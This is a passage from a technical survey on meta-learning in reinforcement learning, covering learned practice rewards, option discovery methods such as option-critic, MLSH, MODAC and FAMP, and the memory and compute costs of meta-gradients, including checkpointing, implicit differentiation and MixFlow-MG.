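An agent may also have time to learn when no extrinsic reward is available, as an office robot might at night. *How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) adapted LIRPG to this situation. The agent alternates between matches, which have an extrinsic reward, and practice, which has none and may take place in a different environment.

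After a match, the agent updates its policy using the extrinsic reward. It then practices and updates the policy again using only the intrinsic reward. The outer loop evaluates the resulting policy on experience from the next match, or from the previous match with importance sampling, and adjusts the intrinsic reward with LIRPG's one-update meta-gradient. As in LIRPG, the agent learns the intrinsic reward within a single lifetime.

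A small experiment shows why a good reward has to change as the agent learns. The agent starts with trash at the left end of a corridor eight squares long, and earns 1 each time it delivers trash to a bin at the right end. It can get new trash only at the left end. Rajendran and colleagues froze the policy at two points in training and let the practice reward settle. At the first match, the reward was highest toward the right, which teaches the agent to reach the bin. After 200 matches, when the agent could already do that, the reward was highest when the agent was at the left end without trash, which teaches it to go back for more.

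They also tested the method on Pong and PacMan. In Pong, the agent practiced for 3,000 steps after every match, hitting the ball against a wall instead of playing an opponent. In PacMan, it practiced in the same maze as the match, but without ghosts. They compared the learned practice reward with a fixed random reward and with a network trained to predict the match reward, averaging the results over ten runs.

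Over the same number of matches, agents that practiced with the learned reward improved faster than agents that didn't practice. The random reward gave very poor results, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. In Pong, the learned reward also worked better than the network that predicted the match reward. In PacMan, agents learned much faster at first with that network, probably because eating pellets is already good practice. The learned reward still ended slightly ahead.

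A harder test compares practice with spending the same time on more matches. In Pong, agents learned faster per step when they spent part of their time at the wall, perhaps because returning the ball is easier to learn there. In PacMan, extra matches were better than practice, because the practice maze had no ghosts for the agent to learn to avoid. The value of practice therefore depends heavily on the practice environment, which the designer still has to choose. Very sparse extrinsic rewards also remain a problem, as they do for LIRPG.

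### An outer agent that emits rewards

The reward network can also learn over lifetimes without a meta-gradient. *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) treats the network as a second reinforcement learning agent, whose actions are the rewards it gives to the first. The second agent receives the history of the lifetime and draws each reward from a normal distribution. Its own reward is the first agent's extrinsic returns over the lifetime, and PPO trains both agents.

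The outer agent treats everything the inner agent does, including its learning, as part of the environment, so it needs no derivative of θ with respect to η and no second derivatives. The inner agent can use any learning algorithm, even one that isn't differentiable. In these experiments, it made 64 passes over each batch of experience. Each batch was split into 16 parts, which gives 1,024 gradient steps per batch and 2,048 per lifetime, whereas the lifetime meta-gradient unrolls only five.

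The outer agent learns from a noisier signal than a meta-gradient. A meta-gradient is calculated from the known formula for the policy update, which gives the effect of each intrinsic reward on the policy. The outer agent has to learn this effect by trying different rewards and observing the results over a lifetime. Each round of outer updates used 30 complete lifetimes of 6,000 steps, or 180,000 steps in all.

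Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained separate reward networks for reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button. Each network was trained on 50 variations of its task and tested on 50 others. A new policy then had 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn. Policies trained on the task's sparse reward made almost no progress. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded far more often, and they also did better than policies trained on a hand-designed reward that gave feedback at every step. They did as well on new variations as on the old ones.

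However, the outer loop used that same hand-designed reward as its objective during training, so the method removes the need for such a reward only on new tasks. The results for learned rewards come from only three training runs per task.

In another experiment, the researchers trained one network on ten kinds of task, such as opening a window and pushing a puck, and tested it on five others, such as pulling a lever. The learned reward still improved random policies on the new tasks, but success rates were much lower than on the training tasks. An outer agent that output an advantage for each action instead of a reward did slightly better overall, but its success rates were also much lower on the new tasks.

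Pappalardo and colleagues didn't compare this method with a meta-gradient, and the lifetime meta-gradient experiments used only grid worlds, so it is unknown which is better. The nearest evidence is about learned algorithms rather than rewards. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) cites results in which evolution, another black-box method, often found better algorithms than meta-gradients did.

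*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the black-box approach to train language models. A small language model writes reward formulas that combine a few hand-written scores, such as whether the task succeeded and how good the steps were in each third of the attempt. Each formula trains a separate copy of a larger model, and the copy's success rate on a validation set becomes the small model's reward.

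They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. On two kinds of task not used in the search, a model trained with the best formula succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent with a hand-designed reward for good intermediate steps and 30 percent with a reward for success alone. But the search took 128 training runs, in 16 rounds of eight formulas each.

Another version uses less compute, about as much as eight full training runs, and picks a new formula for each stage of training. It reached 76 percent, even though the final model trained no longer than with the single formula. That fits the corridor experiment, where the best practice reward also changed as the agent improved.

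## Options with learned rewards and terminations (2021)

Each intrinsic reward described so far trains a single policy. An agent with several options needs a reward and a termination function for each one, and writing them by hand takes a lot of knowledge about the task. One way to avoid this work is to train every option on the task's own reward.

### Training every option on the extrinsic reward

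Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, derived gradients of the extrinsic return for both the option policies and the termination functions, so the designer only has to choose the number of options. Most earlier methods had searched for subgoals, which are useful states for the agent to reach, and then trained a policy for each one. In the worst case, that training takes as much data and computation as solving the whole task. In option-critic, the option policies learn by an ordinary policy gradient. For the terminations, suppose option $o$ is running when the agent arrives in state $s$. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the expected return if the option continues, and $V(s)$ the expected return if the manager chooses again. The value of arriving in $s$ is then

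$$U(s,o) = \big(1-\beta_o(s)\big)\,Q(s,o) + \beta_o(s)\,V(s)$$

and its derivative with respect to the stopping probability $\beta_o(s)$ is $V(s) - Q(s,o)$. If continuing is worth 0.6 and choosing again is worth 0.7, raising the stopping probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the return, so the update raises it. If continuing were worth more, the update would lower it.

Bacon and colleagues tested the option-critic agent in a grid of four connected rooms and moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. On average over 350 runs, the agent recovered faster than two agents without options. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although the researchers hadn't built in any knowledge of doorways.

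Options trained this way often shrink until each lasts a single step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that an agent can behave optimally with single actions alone, so maximizing the return gives it no reason to keep longer options. The termination update can make this worse. If the manager always picks the option with the highest value, $V(s)$ is the largest $Q(s,o)$, so $V(s) - Q(s,o)$ is never negative and the update can raise the stopping probability but never lower it. Klissarov and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which one option runs through every episode.

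*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) counters the shrinking with a deliberation cost, a fixed penalty $c$ for switching options. The update raises the stopping probability only if $V(s) - Q(s,o)$ exceeds $c$. In the example, the difference of 0.1 raises it if $c$ is 0.05 but not if $c$ is 0.2. Researchers still use this kind of termination gradient. For instance, *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies option-critic to neural networks that use only some of their parts for each input.

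Option-critic was designed for a single task. In *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies*, Frans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained options for reuse across many tasks. Their algorithm, MLSH, draws a random task and starts with an untrained manager. It trains only the manager for a while, then trains the manager and the options together on the task reward. It then discards the manager, keeps the options and draws another task.

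The warm-up period matters because an option can specialize only if the manager uses it for the right purpose. Suppose the goal is in one of two places and the agent has two options. If the manager chooses at random, the best each option can do is head for the midpoint between them. Once the manager has learned where the goal is, each option can specialize in one place.

MLSH has an inner and an outer loop but no meta-gradient. Frans and colleagues assume that the warm-up makes the manager optimal for the current options. At that optimum, a small change in the manager doesn't change the return, so a derivative through the manager's learning would contribute nothing. The assumption sometimes fails, but it was accurate enough for training in their experiments. Trained on a set of mazes, MLSH learned options that made a simulated four-legged robot walk in three directions. It has no termination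 functions, so every option runs for a fixed number of steps (200 in the robot tasks).

In *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals*, Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues (2021) argue that training all options on the same task reward may not produce behaviors useful across tasks. Their algorithm, MODAC (Meta-gradients for Option Discovery using Actor-Critic), gives each option its own reward and termination function and learns both by meta-gradient.

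### Four networks and two loops

MODAC divides the agent into four networks:

| Network | Input | Output | What trains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | State and task | An option or a single action | Inner loop, on extrinsic reward |
| Option policies | State | Action probabilities for each option | Inner loop, on each option's own reward |
| Option rewards | State | A reward for each option and action | Outer loop |
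| Option terminations | State | A stopping probability for each option | Outer loop |

Only the manager receives the task, such as the location of the goal. The options have to be useful without this information, so one might lead to a particular room and help with every goal there. The manager can also choose single actions. If all the options lead to doorways, for example, the manager can use an option to reach the door and then single actions to reach a goal in the middle of the room.

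In the inner loop, the agent draws a task $g$ and collects experience. Each option that runs updates its policy, and the manager updates its own policy at the states where it made a choice:

$$\theta^o \leftarrow \theta^o + \alpha\,\big(G^o_t - v^o(s_t)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi^o(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$$\theta^M \leftarrow \theta^M + \alpha\,\big(G^M_t - v^M(s_t, g)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi^M(o \mid s_t, g)$$

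Here $v^o$ and $v^M$ are value functions, which the agent trains at the same time. The two returns differ in both their rewards and their discounts. The option's return uses its learned reward $r^o$, with the probability of continuing as the discount:

$$G^o_t = r^o_{t+1} + \big(1-\beta_o(s_{t+1})\big)\,r^o_{t+2} + \big(1-\beta_o(s_{t+1})\big)\big(1-\beta_o(s_{t+2})\big)\,r^o_{t+3} + \cdots$$

(The paper's printed formula raises the latest value of 1 − β to a power instead of multiplying the factors. If β is constant, the two versions differ only by a constant factor.)

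The manager's return uses the extrinsic reward and an ordinary discount. If the chosen option runs for $n$ steps, the return is, up to a constant factor,

$$G^M_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma^{j-1}\, r^{\text{ex}}_{t+j} \;-\; \gamma^{n-1} c \;+\; \gamma^{n}\, v^M(s_{t+n}, g)$$

where $c$ is a switching cost that the manager pays whenever an option ends.

After five inner updates, the agent collects a validation trajectory with the updated manager and options, normally on another random task. The outer loop then changes the reward and termination parameters η of each option:

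$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha_\eta\,\big(G^M_t - v^M(s_t, g)\big)\;\nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi^o_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

The last factor comes from backpropagating through the inner updates. If an option's action led to a better result than the manager's value function predicted, the outer loop adjusts η so that training would have made that action more likely. The validation task usually differs from the training task, so a reward that produces behavior useful for only one goal tends to score badly.

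### How a termination function gets credit

An option's termination function serves as the discount in the option's return, so it determines how much later rewards influence the option's policy. It also determines when the manager regains control.

The meta-gradient accounts for the first effect. Suppose an option's policy turns right at a junction with probability 0.5, and that this leads to a doorway. The option's reward is 0 at the doorway and 1 for the next step, into the room. The return for turning right is then 1 − β, where β is the stopping probability at the doorway. With a step size of 0.1 and a log-probability derivative of 0.5, and ignoring the value function, the update gives θ′ = 0.05 × (1 − β). Each unit of β lowers θ′ by 0.05. If the validation trajectory shows that turning right more often would improve the extrinsic return by 0.2 per unit of θ′, the derivative of that return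 with respect to β is −0.05 × 0.2 = −0.01. The outer loop therefore lowers β, which gives the reward for entering the room more influence on the turn at the junction.

The meta-gradient leaves out the second effect. In their appendix, Veeriah and colleagues derive the update from how the rewards and terminations change the manager's return through the option policies, and the only log-probability in the result is that of the option's action. But the agent's behavior also depends on whether the option stops, which happens with probability β at each step. A full gradient would also include the derivative of log β for each step at which the option stopped and of log(1 − β) for each step at which it continued, weighted by how good the results were.

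The two effects can push β in opposite directions. At the doorway, continuing might be worth 0.6 and a new choice by the manager 0.7. Option-critic would therefore raise β, while MODAC would lower it to strengthen what the option learns about the junction. In effect, MODAC learns terminations as discounts for training the options, then uses the same values to decide when options end. It may still learn good stopping points, but its update doesn't directly reward them.

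### Why the manager pays for switching

The manager can reproduce anything an option does by choosing the same actions one at a time, which also lets it change its choice at every step. A manager that maximizes only the extrinsic return therefore has no long-term incentive to use options. If it stops using them, the option policies get no data, and the outer loop has no option behavior to evaluate.

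The switching cost gives the manager a reason to make fewer decisions. If the goal is 20 steps away, $c$ is 0.05 and there is no discount, reaching it with single actions incurs a total penalty of 20 × 0.05 = 1, which cancels a goal reward of 1. With four options of five steps each, the penalty is 0.2. As Veeriah and colleagues explain, the switching cost discourages the manager from choosing single actions too often. It can't directly teach a termination function to stop less often, because the meta-gradient doesn't account for that effect.

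The best cost depends on the environment. Among values from 0 to 0.07 in a small grid, training with 0.05 produced the most useful options for new tasks. The cost was set to 0.03 for 3D mazes and 0.1 for Atari games. It applies only while the agent is learning its options. Later managers are trained without it, so they use the options only if these help with the task.

### Four rooms and larger mazes

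To test the options, Veeriah and colleagues froze the option policies and terminations after training and gave them to a new, randomly initialized manager, which had to learn tasks outside the training set. They compared MODAC with MLSH, option-critic extended to many tasks, and a flat agent, an actor-critic learner that uses only single actions. The managers in all three option-based agents could also choose single actions, and the researchers tuned each agent separately.

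The grid had four connected rooms, with the training goals in three of them. Of the four options MODAC learned, three each led to one of the rooms with goals, and the fourth was redundant, leading to one of two rooms depending on where it started. When MODAC learned eight options, five led to rooms with goals, two mostly moved left, and one had no clear purpose.

The options in the grid lasted 5.46 steps on average. New managers chose them for 56 percent of their decisions, but because each choice lasted several steps, options controlled more than 85 percent of the agent's actions. Over six runs, managers with MODAC's options learned the new goals faster than both the flat agent and managers with options from MLSH or option-critic.

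The larger experiments used DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. The four sets of tasks included finding a goal and collecting objects, and the layout changed in every episode. For each set, MODAC learned five options in small or simple mazes over 200 million frames, and new managers then used those options in larger or harder mazes. The options lasted 12 steps on average and controlled more than 95 percent of the agent's actions. Managers often explored with options and switched to single actions close to the goal.

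Averaged over six runs, managers with MODAC's options learned faster than the flat agent in all four task sets and reached higher final scores in three. They also did better than managers with options from MLSH or option-critic in all four.

These learning curves start when the new manager starts, so they leave out the 200 million frames that MODAC used to learn its options. The flat agent had no such training, but MLSH and option-critic also learned their options in advance, so the comparison with them is fairer. For a fair comparison with the flat agent, Veeriah and colleagues trained options for only 5 or 10 million frames in one task set and counted those frames in MODAC's learning curves. MODAC still learned faster. This is good evidence that the options can save more frames within a single new task than it takes to learn them, but it comes from only one of the four task sets. MODAC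 also took nearly six hours to train on the DeepMind Lab tasks, compared with just over three for the flat agent and about four and a half for MLSH.

In another experiment, the researchers learned options for Atari games without using the game score. The training tasks were versions of pixel control, and the researchers hid the ends of episodes so that these wouldn't reveal anything about the real task. They chose four games in which pixel control was already known to help as an auxiliary task. New managers using these options reached higher final scores than the flat agent in three of the four. The managers shared no weights with the options, so the improvement had to come from the options' behavior.

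None of these experiments tests the learned terminations separately from the learned rewards. MODAC might have done as well with a fixed stopping probability, or better with a gradient that included the effect of returning control.

### Options that make a manager quick to train

Kuric and van Hoof (2022), in *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning*, did include that effect. They criticize MLSH for its fixed option lengths and for passing no gradient between the manager and the options. Their algorithm, FAMP (Fast Adaptation of Modular Policies), has no learned rewards. The meta-parameters η are the option policies and termination functions themselves, and only the manager learns in the inner loop:

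$$\theta^M_{j+1} = \theta^M_j + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^M} J^{\text{ex}}\big(\theta^M_j, \eta\big), \qquad j = 0, \ldots, L-1$$

$$\max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_g\Big[J^{\text{ex}}\big(\theta^M_L, \eta\big)\Big]$$

Both loops maximize the extrinsic return, but the outer loop measures it after the manager has made $L$ updates on a new task, so it favors options that help a manager learn quickly. Every task starts with a manager that chooses all options with equal probability.

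FAMP calculates the probability that each option was running at each step, given the states and actions so far. These probabilities depend on the termination functions, because a switch is more likely where β is high. The gradient therefore gives a termination function credit for returning control to the manager. It also updates every option that could have produced an action, not only the one that was running.

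FAMP needs no switching cost, because if its options lasted only one step, the manager would have to learn a separate choice for nearly every state, which it couldn't do in a few updates. The best option length also depends on the number of options. With four goals and four options, each option can run all the way to one goal without terminating. With only two options, the agent has to build the routes from shared pieces, so the options must stop earlier. This is a good argument against fixing one length in advance.

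Kuric and van Hoof tested FAMP on a simulated taxi that had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination without observing the location of either. They trained the options on 48 combinations of locations and tested them on 12 others, over nine runs. FAMP learned the new tasks faster than MLSH and finished with a better score, −0.315. An agent trained from scratch needed more than 200 episodes to overtake FAMP and finished at −0.284. Replacing the learned terminations with fixed lengths made FAMP worse.

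FAMP also did better than MLSH in mazes with a simulated four-legged robot. On the training mazes, however, options with fixed lengths worked slightly better than those with learned terminations, and their results varied less. Kuric and van Hoof suggest this is because the robot, unlike the taxi, doesn't have to switch options at an exact position.

Another version let the options change in the inner loop. It did almost as well as FAMP with the taxi, but in the robot mazes it was the worst of the methods that learned from earlier tasks. When everything can adapt, the agent can solve a new task by changing its options, so training does less to make them reusable.

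Like most of MODAC's learning curves, these results count only experience on new tasks. Kuric and van Hoof trained each meta-learning method beforehand until it stopped improving or had run for a week. They left MODAC out of the comparison because its manager requires the current task's identity as input, so it is unclear which method finds better options.

### Clear task boundaries and shared credit

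Klissarov and colleagues credit meta-learning methods, including MODAC, with finding options that transfer to new tasks. They mainly criticize existing methods for needing a specially arranged set of tasks with clear boundaries between tasks and episodes. A robot working continuously in a changing building might not have such boundaries.

They suggest that in-context learning, in which a model adapts through its memory as RL² does, may be a simpler and more scalable way to get the same abilities. Their example is the Adaptive Agent (AdA), a transformer that adapts to unfamiliar tasks in a large simulated world about as quickly as people do. But AdA is an example of adaptation in general, and it doesn't produce separate options that another agent could reuse.

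Meta-gradients can also help with longer behaviors in a single task if the behaviors already exist. *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions* (Hosu, Rebedea and Pascanu, 2025) used meta-gradients with macro-actions, which are fixed sequences of actions such as "left, left, fire". A macro-action has no policy of its own and stops when the sequence ends.

Macro-actions reduce the number of decisions in an episode but increase the number of choices at each one. With four actions and $N$ decisions, there are $4^N$ possible sequences of choices. Adding 12 macro-actions gives 16 choices per decision. Since 16 is 4², the number of possible sequences shrinks only if the agent makes fewer than half as many decisions. Many of the macro-actions have similar effects, but an ordinary Q-learning agent has to learn about each one separately.

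Hosu and colleagues therefore learn a matrix Σ of similarities between actions, including macro-actions, and add a penalty to the agent's usual loss:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = w\,\big\lVert Q(s,\cdot) - \Sigma\, Q(s,\cdot)\big\rVert^2$$

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, and every entry of Σ is 0.5. Then ΣQ is 0.5 for both actions, and the penalty pulls their values together. If the agent finds that one action is good, its estimate of the other action's value rises too.

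The entries of Σ are the meta-parameters. The agent makes an update with the penalty, measures the error in its Q-values on other stored experience, and uses the meta-gradient to adjust Σ. The outer objective is therefore prediction accuracy rather than the agent's score, so a matrix can improve the outer objective without helping the agent choose better actions.

In practice, the method did help agents choose actions. Hosu and colleagues took the 32 most frequent macro-actions from recordings of human Atari players and added them to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent. In Breakout, the macro-actions alone lowered the score from 380 to 253, but adding the learned similarities raised it to 884. The method outperformed plain Rainbow in almost every Atari game and with both sets of attack combinations in the fighting game Street Fighter II. Some of the smaller gains may come from tuning, since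 the researchers tuned the agents for each game and the new method had two extra settings to adjust.

A matrix learned in one game could also help in a similar game. In Space Invaders, an agent using the frozen matrix from Breakout scored 15,294, compared with 16,668 with the game's own matrix and 12,629 for plain Rainbow. With the matrix from Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, it scored only 7,869. Hosu and colleagues used one matrix for all states in a game, although two movement sequences can have the same effect next to a wall and very different effects in the open.

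## The memory and time that unrolled differentiation takes

Most of the agents described so far unroll only a few updates. The agents with lifetime rewards and MODAC unrolled five, and those with learned questions usually unrolled ten. A longer unroll captures more of the effect of η, but the computer has to store a record of every update it will differentiate, and with a large network that record soon fills the memory.

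### Forward and reverse mode

Software can apply the chain rule in two directions. For example, a calculation might have two steps, $a = x^2$ followed by $b = a^3$. At x = 2, where a = 4, the first step has derivative 2x = 4 and the second has derivative 3a² = 48. The derivative of b with respect to x is their product, 4 × 48 = 192.

Forward mode finds the derivatives during the calculation. It computes a and its derivative, 4, after which it can discard x, and then computes b and its derivative, 48 × 4. Reverse mode, which backpropagation uses, finishes the calculation and then multiplies the derivatives from the end, starting with 48. It needs a to find the 48 and x to find the 4, so it has to keep both values until the backward pass reaches them.

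Reverse mode finds the derivatives of a single output with respect to all the inputs in one backward pass, while forward mode needs a separate pass for every input. The outer objective is a single number and a reward network may have thousands of weights, so meta-gradient software normally uses reverse mode. Reverse mode must store what every update computed, including the policy parameters, the optimizer's internal state, and the activations (the outputs of each network layer for each input in the batch).

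### Products with the Hessian

Going backward through a gradient step also involves the Hessian, as in the earlier formula for several updates. The full matrix is too large to store, but the backward pass needs only its product with a vector. Let $u_k$ be the derivative of the outer objective with respect to $\theta_k$. For plain gradient steps on the inner objective $J$, the backward pass starts with the last $u$ and computes

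$$u_k = u_{k+1} + \alpha H_k\, u_{k+1}$$

at each update. It also multiplies $u_{k+1}$ by the direct effect of η on that update and adds the result to the meta-gradient.

To find the product $Hu$ without building $H$, the software multiplies the gradient by $u$, which gives a single number, and differentiates that number:

$$Hu = \nabla_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta J \cdot u\big), \qquad u \text{ held constant}$$

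For example, let $J = \theta_1^2\theta_2$, with θ = (1, 2) and u = (1, 3). The gradient is $(2\theta_1\theta_2,\ \theta_1^2)$, and its dot product with u is $2\theta_1\theta_2 + 3\theta_1^2$. The gradient of that expression is $(2\theta_2 + 6\theta_1,\ 2\theta_1)$, or (10, 2). The full Hessian has rows (4, 2) and (2, 0), and multiplying it by u gives the same answer. This Hessian-vector product takes only a few times as long to compute as an ordinary gradient, however many parameters there are.

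### Storing T updates

Suppose the agent unrolls $T$ updates. Let $A$ be the memory for the activations of one update, $P$ the memory for the policy parameters and $S$ the memory for the optimizer's numbers. If the software stores everything, it needs

$$T\,(A + P + S)$$

Checkpointing reduces this by saving only the parameters and optimizer numbers from each update. When the backward pass reaches an update, the software runs it again from the saved values, uses the new activations and deletes them. It therefore holds only one set of activations at a time:

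$$A + T\,(P + S)$$

Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) give both formulas in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* and note that $A$ is typically much larger than $P + S$.

A network with 100 million 32-bit parameters takes 0.4 GB. The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every parameter, which adds 0.8 GB, so each saved update takes 1.2 GB. If each update also produces 10 GB of activations, storing everything for 20 updates takes 20 × 11.2 = 224 GB. Checkpointing takes 10 + 20 × 1.2 = 34 GB, which fits on a single large processor.

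The drawback is that every update has to run twice. If each update takes one unit of time and the backward pass takes as long as running all the updates once, the total time for 20 updates rises from 40 units to 60.

Xu and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a meta-gradient takes about as much computation as the forward computation, and Kemaev and colleagues also call the two comparable. This estimate counts arithmetic operations, and the forward computation includes all $T$ updates plus the outer evaluation, so doubling $T$ doubles both. An agent that would have made those updates anyway therefore trains a few times more slowly, whether it unrolls five updates or fifty. The estimate does not cover memory, and a run that needs more memory than is available will fail.

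A more efficient implementation can also reduce time and memory by a constant factor. *GradMem* (2026) describes a language model that stores text in a small memory by gradient descent. Training it requires differentiating twice through attention, the part that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the others. With 1,024 tokens, a more efficient implementation of this step cut the backward pass from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to 30 GB.

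### Reversing the updates

A program doesn't need to save old parameters if it can recover them from the new ones. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, did this for gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a velocity for each parameter. At every update, the optimizer multiplies the velocity by a number such as 0.9, adds a contribution from the new gradient and moves the parameter by the result.

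To undo an update, the program subtracts the last movement from the parameters, recomputes the gradient at the old position, removes its contribution from the velocity and divides by 0.9. With exact arithmetic, it could return to the start of training, but computers round numbers, and each division by 0.9 enlarges the rounding errors. Over 100 backward steps, an early error grows to about 38,000 times its original size.

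Maclaurin and colleagues therefore saved the digits that each multiplication by 0.9 would have lost. This takes an average of 0.15 bits per parameter per update, about 200 times less than a 32-bit number. For 100 million parameters, that is about 2 MB per update instead of 400 MB. They used the method to learn 800 step sizes for a small image classifier, one for each combination of 100 updates, four layers, and weights or biases.

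Training destroys some information, so it has to be saved. An optimizer that works well takes many starting points to the same result, so you can't tell from the result alone where training began. Whether training can be reversed also depends on the optimizer. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even gradient descent without momentum isn't reversible, and that reversing an optimizer causes numerical problems in practice.

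### Forward mode for a few meta-parameters

Forward mode avoids the problem because it needs no backward pass through the training updates. In *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) update the derivative dθ/dη whenever θ changes. The old parameters can then be overwritten, so memory doesn't grow with the number of updates.

Forward mode stores the derivative of the policy parameters with respect to the meta-parameters, which has one entry for each pair of the two. With 100 million policy parameters, it takes 0.4 GB per meta-parameter. Learning γ and λ would therefore need 0.8 GB, whether the unroll covers 20 updates or 20,000. A reward network with 10,000 weights would need 4 TB, and each update would require 10,000 derivative calculations. This makes forward mode practical for a few meta-parameters but not for a neural network's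 weights.

Another advantage is that the derivative is available after every update, so Franceschi and colleagues could adjust settings during a speech-recognition run instead of waiting for it to end. The trace that Xu and colleagues used in 2018 approximates the same calculation.

### Implicit differentiation

The methods above all follow the path that training took. Implicit differentiation uses only the end point. Suppose the inner loop has converged to parameters θ\*(η), where the gradient of the inner objective $J$ is zero. If η changes slightly, θ\* has to move so that the gradient stays zero. This condition gives

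$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial\eta}$$

where both second derivatives are taken at θ\*. No earlier parameters appear in the formula, so nothing from the path has to be stored.

In the earlier example, each update moved a prediction θ a tenth of the way toward a target η. The Hessian is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the formula directly gives 1, the value that unrolling approaches as the number of updates grows.

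Inverting the Hessian of a large network is impossible in practice, but again only a product with a vector is necessary. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, find it with conjugate gradient, a method that solves such equations using only Hessian-vector products. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, use a sum known as the Neumann series:

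$$-H^{-1} = \alpha\big[I + (I + \alpha H) + (I + \alpha H)^2 + \cdots\big]$$

With α = 0.1, the first three terms in the example add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271, the same result as unrolling three updates. Lorraine and colleagues prove more generally that, near the optimum, keeping a certain number of terms is equivalent to unrolling that many updates, but the memory stays constant.

Lorraine and colleagues tuned millions of settings this way, including the weights of a network that modifies training images, using only a few times as much memory and computation as ordinary training. They consider the series more stable than conjugate gradient, but *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) warns that both can be unstable and that α needs careful tuning. If the Hessian in the example were −30 instead of −1, the terms with α = 0.1 would be proportional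 to 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, and the sum would diverge. Researchers are still reducing the resources these methods need. *BROS* (2026), for example, saves memory by making updates in small, randomly chosen subspaces of the parameters and correcting the resulting bias in the Hessian-vector products.

The assumption that the inner loop converges does not suit most of the agents described so far. LIRPG changes η after every policy update, and MODAC after every five. In the example, the true effect of η after three updates is 0.271, so the answer of 1 from implicit differentiation is almost four times the true value. With a neural network that is still far from an optimum, the answer may even have the wrong sign.

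Even if the inner loop converged, its end point wouldn't show how quickly the agent got there. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning a great deal but leaves the best policy unchanged. The implicit derivative with respect to the potential is therefore zero, however much the shaping would increase the agent's lifetime reward. An objective that scores the whole learning process needs derivatives taken through that process.

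Rajeswaran and colleagues had a similar problem because their meta-parameters were a network's starting weights, whose influence fades as training continues. They added a penalty for moving away from those weights, which makes the result of training depend on them. With a strong enough penalty, the inner problem also has a single optimum. This works well for learning a new image-recognition task from a few examples, where only the final classifier matters.

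### MixFlow-MG

Kemaev and colleagues' MixFlow-MG (Mixed-Flow Meta-Gradients) computes the exact derivative over an unroll but uses less memory for each update. It improves on the usual way of computing Hessian-vector products.

An inner update contains a forward and a backward pass through the network. Standard software applies reverse mode to the whole update, so it must also store the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. MixFlow-MG avoids this by using the symmetry of the Hessian. Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, multiplying a vector by the Hessian from the left gives the same numbers as multiplying it from the right. Reverse mode computes one product and forward mode computes the other, so MixFlow-MG can use forward mode, which doesn't need to store the intermediate results.

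The calculation has four steps:

1. The program makes the $T$ updates with the gradient as a separate input to each one. It saves the parameters, the optimizer's numbers and the gradient.
2. Going backward, it reaches an update with the vector $u$. It applies reverse mode to the optimizer's arithmetic only, which gives a vector $w$, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the inner gradient. For plain gradient steps, $w$ is just α times $u$.
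3. It computes the inner gradients with respect to θ and η again, and uses forward mode to find how they change when θ moves in the direction $w$. The change in the gradient for θ is the Hessian-vector product. The change in the gradient for η is the matching product with the mixed derivatives.
4. It adds these products to $u$ and to the meta-gradient, then moves to the previous update.

Switching to forward mode requires changing only a few lines of code. In a transformer, the default method must store data for every layer during this calculation. Forward mode can reuse the same memory for each layer, so it saves more in models with more layers.

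Kemaev and colleagues tested MixFlow-MG on three tasks: learning a separate step size for each parameter, learning a network's starting weights, and learning how much weight to give each training example. In all three, the inner loop trained a language model. For each task, they tried 135 configurations, combining five model sizes from 57 to 306 million parameters with three values each for the number of updates (2, 4 or 8), the batch size and the text length.

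Dynamic memory holds the activations and is reused for each update. Among the configurations that fit on the processor, MixFlow-MG reduced it by about 75 percent in 80 percent of cases, and by more than 90 percent in the best ones. Memory use and running time both fell in every configuration. The median time saving was 12 percent, with a maximum of 25 percent on GPUs and 20 percent on TPUs, Google's processors.

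Part of the gain comes from saving the gradients, which the default method in the benchmark didn't do. Kemaev and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a model with 489 million parameters:

| Method | Memory on GPU | Memory on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 180.1 GB | 123.7 GB |
| Default with saved gradients | 182.4 GB | 130.8 GB |
| Mixed mode | 174.8 GB | 43.8 GB |
| Mixed mode with saved gradients | 54.8 GB | 46.9 GB |

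On the GPU, neither change helps much alone, but together they cut memory by more than two-thirds. On the TPU, mixed mode provides the whole memory reduction, and saving the gradients only speeds up the computation.

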